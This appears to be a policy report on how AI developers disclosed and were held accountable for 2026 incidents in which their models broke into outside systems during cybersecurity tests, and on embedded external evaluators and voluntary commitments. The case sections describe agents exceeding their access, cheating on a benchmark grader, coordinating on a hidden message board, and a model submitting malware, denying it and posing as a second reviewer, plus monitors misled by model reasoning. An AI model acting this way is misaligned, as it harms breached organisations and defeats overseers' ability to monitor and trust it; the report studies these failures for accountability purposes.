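The example assumes that firms do not mind helping their rivals. In practice, a developer may lose sales if a competitor fixes a weakness quickly, which increases the private cost of sharing. The example also assumes that every report is useful, but hundreds of trivial reports would waste the recipients' time. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends narrow, clearly defined categories.

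### Which legal risks hold companies back?

The first obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. The six members of the Forum compete for many of the same customers, and a meeting about dangerous capabilities could easily turn into a discussion of forthcoming products. Agreeing to postpone a risky feature might be responsible, but it would also restrict what customers could buy. The Forum limits what members may share and how they may use it, with legal rules designed to ensure antitrust compliance. These limits should be enough for exchanging jailbreaks, but a joint decision to delay a model would be much harder to defend.

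The second risk is that a report will be used as evidence against the company that made it. SAFE's draft would have members preserve the records an opposing lawyer would want, including the agent's instructions and permissions. A private exchange's promise of confidentiality may not stop a court from ordering disclosure. Gold Eagle raises similar concerns. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that banks submitting flaws could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits.

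The 2015 sharing law reduces some of these risks. When a company meets its conditions, the law protects it from liability and antitrust claims for sharing cyber-threat information, and exempts what it shares with the federal government from public-records requests. But K&L Gates cautions that a report sent through Carnegie Mellon may not count as sharing with the government. The law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025). It may cover a description of how an agent got past a server's defences but not a record of an agent misunderstanding its instructions.

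Congress has also let the law lapse more than once since September 2025 and then renewed it for short periods. Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, reported in September that the House had approved an extension only until 11 December 2026. Because the law keeps expiring, a company cannot rely much on its protection when deciding whether to build a reporting programme.

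The Forum adds that companies will share less if telling their peers about an event automatically obliges them to report it to a regulator. It wants formal duties to cover defined, serious incidents, and voluntary channels to handle near misses and early warnings. Its members have a stake in this advice because they would benefit from narrow duties, but the calculation above supports part of it. Near misses are hard for a regulator to discover, and the companies that know about them need a reason to disclose them.

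### How much should the public learn?

Secrecy is easiest to justify while a flaw is unfixed, because publishing it would endanger the software's users, and the people who most need to know about it are those who can fix it. There is also a reasonable case for keeping the names of companies that report near misses confidential for longer, if they would not report them otherwise.

But none of these schemes gives affected people much chance to question a company. Under SAFE's draft, the payroll company would hear about the agent's attempt to log in, but the nurses whose bank details were on the server might not. The Linux Foundation wrote that SAFE would concentrate on learning and not on "blame or enforcement". That is a sensible way to get honest reports, but SAFE would not be a forum in Bovens's sense unless it could also judge members' conduct and expose them to consequences.

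The sharing calculation also leaves these people out. It includes the 5 lost to bad publicity but not the benefit to customers when that publicity helps them avoid a careless supplier. If that benefit were large enough, a confidential report could be worse for society than a public one. It might still be better than no report, so the choice depends on how many companies would stop reporting if their reports had to be public.

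*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the reporter's anonymity and what happens after a report as separate design choices, so an exchange can hide who reported a near miss and still publish what happened. It could also publish the number of reports each quarter, the kinds of systems involved, how long repairs took and how many members missed a deadline. Moussouris wants Gold Eagle to record a baseline now so people can later judge whether it helped. The same advice applies to SAFE and the Forum.

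A company has a much weaker case for secrecy once its agent has entered someone else's system and both sides have fixed the vulnerability. Publishing the facts then gives attackers little help, and it helps the victim and the company's other customers decide whether to trust the company again. SAFE's 30-day factual report could provide those facts, but the words "when appropriate" let a company withhold a report because it would be embarrassing. The final rules could prevent this by allowing delay only for a stated security or legal reason, and by having someone other than the company decide when that reason no longer applies.

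## What did companies disclose when their models broke into real systems?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. SAFE was still a draft at the time, and the companies had no common rule on what to tell the public or how soon, and their accounts differ widely.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most a model could do. That is reasonable if the model cannot reach the internet, but in these cases it could.

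### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, published first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it said that an autonomous AI agent had entered its production systems and reached some internal data and credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in their research systems. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which drew on a conference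 talk by OpenAI. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

In that first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally and that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". It did not mention earlier warnings. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes several:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
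- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Over three days they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

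On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post says they "should" have, which admits a fault that the report's wording does not.

Hugging Face also revised its account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, then corrected the length of the attack and its description of the data. Its first notice had said that it was still assessing the effects on customers. Fortune (2026) contrasted the 23-page reconstruction with OpenAI's update at the time, which had seven bullet points. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models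 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and paused some training. The company's largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also expanded the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different one.

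Outsiders continued to find incidents, and Willison (2026) collects several of their reports in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. In September, independent researchers described OpenAI agents exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, and an undisclosed attack in May on RubyGems, a public software library. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

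### Anthropic revises its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three cases by the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July, three days after the company contacted the victims. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

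All three cases occurred in tests built by Irregular, a security firm that had left an internet connection open. Anthropic initially attributed most of what went wrong to the open connection. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because the prompts had told the models they had no internet access, and the models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was simulated.

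On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed the evidence from that run, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It abandoned its original plan only when told outright that it was on the public internet.

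In the July account, the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real, which gave Anthropic "cautious optimism". But the same model carried on attacking in most of the later replays, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The description of the damage also changed. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. The September account adds that the model downloaded users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account. Anthropic did not name the company, so journalists could not ask the company for its version.

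The September assessment also disclosed the fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried repeatedly to give up, but the command to do so did not work. The model then broke into an outside machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they test unreleased models without safeguards. It has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check Anthropic's interpretation of the worst case, but they have only excerpts from the other cases.

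### Meta and Google confirm what reporters had found

The Information made Meta's case public in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a security flaw at another company, and blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would issue "a full retrospective".

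Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, again during a test by Irregular. It knew by July but confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. Google's reason, which Willison quotes, was that the models had done no harm and had stopped as soon as they determined that a target was real. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), the models took no information from the systems.

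If those facts are right, Google's cases were milder than Anthropic's. But only Google had judged them until a newspaper intervened, and entering a company's systems without permission is serious even if the intruder leaves immediately. Anthropic's experience is another reason for caution, because Anthropic was also reassured when a model stopped, then found that the model usually did not stop.

### The UK institute's test

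The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident between 25 and 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's announcement. Unlike the developers, it had deliberately given the models internet access. In 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action, most by Mythos 5 and a few by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and wrote to its maintainers under invented identities. An outside user warned publicly that the code was malware. The model denied this, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who agreed with it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. The institute published its report on 4 August, a week after the test ended, and later suspended its riskiest cyber tests.

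Anthropic's September assessment found that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" in the company's own four incidents. Anthropic stated that the assessment did not cover the institute's test. A reader who missed that statement could easily conclude that Mythos 5 does not lie about its attacks, although it did so in July.

### How long did it take?

All dates in the table are in 2026. "Unknown" means the companies' statements and the press coverage discussed here do not establish the fact.

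| Case | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When the victims heard | When it became public | Who investigated | What was withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Both companies, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | Name of another service the agents used |
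| Anthropic, first three cases | April or later | Anthropic, 24 July | Two by 30 July; the third by 9 September | 30 July | Anthropic, Irregular, METR | Victims' names, most transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic, METR | Victim's name, transcript |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Meta | Victim's name, date of the attack |
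| Google, three cases | May | Finder unknown; Google knew by July | Unknown | 18 September | Unknown | Everything, until a newspaper asked |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | Unknown, though an outsider spotted the malware | Unknown | 4 August | The institute, Anthropic | Names of the people targeted |

After learning what had happened, OpenAI took one day to tell the public, Anthropic took six days and Google took at least seven weeks. For the victims, the longest delays came earlier, before the developers had noticed anything. The organisation in Anthropic's January case did not know for at least six months that a model had been inside its systems. A reporting deadline that runs from when a company discovers an incident, as in SAFE's draft, would not have shortened that delay.

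### What had no benchmark score shown?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to look for the solutions to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark they were taking. Most had already obtained the right answer to their task by cheating, but they kept going because they had read about the benchmark online and thought the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so OpenAI concluded that the attack had not improved their scores. Someone who saw only the scores would not have known that the agents had cheated or broken into another company.

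The benchmark was part of the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, but in a table of results they would have looked like ordinary failures.

Anthropic had not seen misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and had no permitted solution. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

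Anthropic also learned that a model's written reasoning can mislead the system monitoring it. In the malicious-package case, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave it only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

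Some of the most useful disclosures were about decisions people made. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task could not be done. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and the company released it even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A forum could question managers about this decision and about OpenAI's decision in June to let a suspicious test continue. Without the reports, outsiders would not have known to ask about either.

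### Who asked for more?

The first public demands were for more information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted "far more details" about the Hugging Face attack and about how companies use AI internally (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, posted 13 points to investigate.

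OpenAI replied that it was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee, and would publish a technical report. It published the report about a month later, with a blog post that partly answers Schulman's question by quoting the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

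Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta 18 questions on 7 August, the day after the company promised its retrospective. She asked for a time-stamped timeline, the model's full instructions and complete transcripts. She also asked whether Meta had told any federal agency and whether its models had broken into anything before. She gave Meta until 7 September to answer, though a single senator cannot compel a company to reply, and argued that Congress should set federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. Two members of the House had already cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

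All of these people were asking for more than an outside investigation, but answers to Blunt Rochester's questions would have given an investigator most of what they needed. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to independent reviews, and each negotiated the terms of its own. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks and let Anthropic employees share confidential information with the investigators.

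### Why don't these cases give an incident rate?

Incident rates at Anthropic and the UK institute can't be compared directly, because the two counted different things under different test conditions. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had broken into real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. It counted only successful break-ins, and most of its runs probably had no internet access. The UK institute's figures work out at roughly 1 in 6, but it also counted failed attempts and had deliberately connected its models to the internet.

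Anthropic's own rate depends on which records it includes. Its later search covered about 481 million records, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. The fourth case brought the total to seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million, but Anthropic's models had not become safer between the two searches.

Outsiders do not know how many tests Meta and Google checked. The number of incidents a company publishes is the number that happened, multiplied by the share it finds and by the share of those it publishes. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents. One finds 90% and publishes them all, so the public hears of 18. The other finds half and publishes a fifth of those, so the public hears of two, and the more careful company appears to have had nine times as many incidents.

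In 2026, Anthropic published four cases of its models breaking into real systems, after searching hundreds of millions of records. Google would have appeared to have none if a newspaper had not asked. The timing of the disclosures is also misleading, because they came in a rush from July onwards but the known break-ins go back to January. Anthropic looked for its own only after hearing about OpenAI's.

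Outsiders cannot always tell how many victims there were. OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which one of its models, during a test by Irregular, attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. That incident closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case, in which Claude found signs that other AI agents had already been inside the company's system. Those agents may have been other copies of Claude, since four runs attacked the same company, but OpenAI's model may also have broken into that company. Neither developer named its victim, so anyone adding up the published cases might count one company twice.

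## Who checks what the companies report?

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins comes from the companies whose models caused them. External evaluators, people or organisations outside the developer who test its models or examine its practices, can check these accounts. How much they find depends largely on how much access they have to the company.

### Testing, auditing and embedding

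An outside evaluator accesses a finished or nearly finished model over the internet, gives it tasks and records what it does. This can show that a model writes good attack code or lies to its users, but it shows little about the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers' intentions, was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

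In a compliance audit, the evaluator compares what a company did with what its policy promised. METR did something close to this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An audit can expose that kind of lapse, but it doesn't judge the policy itself, so a company can pass by writing an undemanding one.

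Embedded assessment gives external evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

On 27 June, OpenAI staff let a suspicious test continue after an alert. The incident shows how the methods differ. Someone testing the model from outside would not have known about the alert. An auditor might have checked, probably months later, whether the on-call team followed the written procedure. An embedded evaluator with access to the monitoring system could have seen the alert that day and asked why the test was still running, but might also have made the same mistake as the staff.

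### What did the first embedded assessments find?

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which a misbehaving agent might use to avoid notice. The exercise covered only some of the monitors and was not designed to establish whether Anthropic's agents had misbehaved.

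For the second assessment, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The small team also had too many records to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The report therefore gave the public a second account of the agents' behaviour, but did not fully check what OpenAI had said about its systems.

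OpenAI later allowed an exercise more like the one at Anthropic. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities. Two exercises are a small sample, but in each, one or two outsiders needed only three weeks to find weaknesses the developer had missed, so more probably remain.

### What do the autumn agreements allow?

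In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

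| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, ongoing | Varies. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Limited to what each agreed task needs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affected their conclusions |
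| Delay | METR's first report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors write their own reports, with restrictions on some subjects |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

The four organisations at OpenAI have different jobs. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it works, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

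In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more information, although Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because an internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

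Assessors also have difficulty talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to have permission to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance gets in touch, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about an ignored alert would probably hesitate to approach an assessor on those terms.

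Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), if an approved employee tells Apollo about the alert, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since casual remarks can be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the testimony most likely to embarrass the company.

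Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

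### How often should evaluators report, and to whom?

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, led the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which came out in September, before either company had announced its terms. The paper sets out four options for what evaluators could publish: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. A bare statement may be worse than nothing, because it can reassure readers without telling them what the evaluators found.

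The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. Each should explain what the evaluators examined and found, their evidence and uncertainty, and which of their recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer could read a draft and remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but could not delete a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers whether the removed information mattered to the conclusions.

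Assessment should also be continuous, so that evaluators can check whether a fix still works after the developer changes its models. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews only as a stopgap. An annual audit, such as the one Illinois requires of large frontier developers, would be too infrequent to keep up with these changes. Anthropic, for example, went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2 between February and November 2026.

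When a developer does not deal with a concern, there may be no formal procedure for escalating it, or it may go to a senior employee, the board or a government body. The paper recommends making one senior employee formally responsible for the response and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or an equivalent. The developer should then publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. Particularly serious concerns that still remain unresolved should go to the government.

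The OpenAI pilots follow these recommendations fairly well on escalation inside the company. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to executives and then to the board's safety committee, which will also receive Transluce's complete findings. The published terms do not mention escalation to a government, and they provide for one report on a six-week pilot rather than the recommended quarterly reports.

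Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded evaluators may come across trade secrets, uncover conduct that leads to a lawsuit, and take up the time of busy staff. They suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. These precautions are familiar in other industries, so the drawbacks seem manageable for companies of this size.

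### How independent are the evaluators?

Money is the most obvious threat to independence. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

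Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it useful knowledge of how employers use models but also a reason not to alarm those employers.

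Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but he thinks the company's assignment looks much like contract work.

Unpaid evaluators still depend on the developer for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the people it was checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Accountants normally have to withdraw from an audit if they have lived with or dated the people being audited.

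Some of METR's conduct since then counts against this criticism. In November, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and revealed how much evidence the company had removed from its main report, neither of which was in Anthropic's interest. But readers cannot know what METR might have written if it had not needed to return, and future staff may not act as well as the present staff.

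Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks. Those officials have power mainly because a bank cannot choose them or send them away, and the comparison leaves this out. METR did not always present itself as this kind of check. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

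No evaluator in these agreements answers to workers. The agreements cover alignment, monitoring, safeguards and the speed of AI research. A nurses' union cannot ask METR to find out what Anthropic knows about its models' effects on hospital jobs, and has no say in choosing the evaluators. The public can read the reports but cannot demand a follow-up. The evaluators can inform a forum in Bovens's sense, but another body has to impose any consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI could give workers and the public more influence without waiting for a law, for instance by letting unions and consumer groups propose questions for each quarterly report.

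### Would an industry standards body do better?

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

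FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it through fees. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

An AI equivalent could solve some of the problems above. If every developer paid into a common fund, none could punish an unwelcome finding by hiring a different evaluator. The body could give all developers the same tests, making the results easier to compare. It could also pay enough to attract specialists, and it could update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. Hassabis wanted testing that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

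The main objection is that the companies would be regulating themselves. They might write standards they already meet, or standards too expensive for smaller rivals to meet. MLCommons has a milder version of this problem with its chatbot grades. A developer could also leave a voluntary body that threatened to delay its next model.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She said somebody also has to set measurement standards, tell the people affected about failed results, make companies fix the faults, and decide who is responsible for what. Otherwise, she warned, evaluation might become "a checkbox exercise". She pointed out that third-party assessment has already proved limited in other fields, including finance and aviation.

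Antitrust law is another complication because it already limits what the Frontier Model Forum's members can agree on. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that collective safety mattered more than waiting for an exemption. Kitson also described a proposed exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. This exemption would not cover an agreement among a body's members to hold back models that failed its tests.

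The FINRA model therefore seems promising only if the body has legal backing like FINRA's. Without that backing, the body might still improve testing and funding, but the companies that most need supervision would be the least likely to stay.

### Is it too early for auditing?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of this discussion is premature because an auditor needs a precise claim to check. An accountant can compare a company's stated revenue with its invoices because accounting has settled rules on what counts as revenue. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no similar rules exist for the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

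She thinks developers' claims about this risk are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. The evaluation methods are also unsettled. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. An auditor who certified a statement such as "the risk is low" would be relying on the same unsettled judgement as the company that made it. This is awkward for the companies that signed the White House accord, because they have until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

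Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists for now, by forming hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. She sees three benefits:

- Developers could learn in detail what their competitors do about safety and try it themselves. Sharing this privately is difficult for social and legal reasons.
- Scientists outside the industry could join the debate over standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but have much less to gain from rapid development.
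- Other people could judge the evaluators. If a report gives its evidence and methods, a developer will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

She thinks the Hugging Face investigation came fairly close to this ideal, because a careful reader of the report could interpret the incident about as well as she could. But METR did not publish the prompts or code it had used.

Her argument is persuasive about claims of overall risk, but it applies less well to narrower promises. An auditor can already check whether a company reported an incident within the promised time, gave a tester the promised access, or ran a test before release. None of these checks requires a scientific understanding of how people could lose control of AI. They would show outsiders whether a company kept its promises, though a company that passed them all could still be dangerous.

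Anthropic responds to demands for published evidence by saying that some of it can be examined only in confidence. Information about weaknesses may help criminals, and details of computing power or training are commercially valuable. The company therefore shows this evidence to evaluators, who report their conclusions to the public. Secrecy is harder to justify for trade secrets than for dangerous information, but protecting trade secrets may also help safety, since publishing a faster training method could speed up a dangerous race.

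METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the public can lose under this arrangement. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

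METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removals and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's argument is strongest here, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

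Evidence can be checked without being published. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence as METR and publish whether it agreed. A public authority could also read the evidence in confidence, as the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade has tried to do. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive. Byrne replied the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not rule out showing it privately to a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

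Byrne's distinction is sound, because a committee of MPs is not a competitor and, unlike METR, it answers to voters. Anthropic might reasonably ask for safeguards against leaks, such as a reading room from which nobody can take copies. If it refused access even on those terms, the public would have to rely on an evaluator that Anthropic chose, and no elected representative could check whether the evidence supported the evaluator's conclusions.

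## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to keep. Since 2023, AI developers have made such promises to the White House, at international summits and in their own policies. A promise to do something specific should be easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, and several groups of researchers have tried to check whether developers kept their promises.

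### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden's White House obtained eight commitments from 16 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming
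- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them
- publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses
- do research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy
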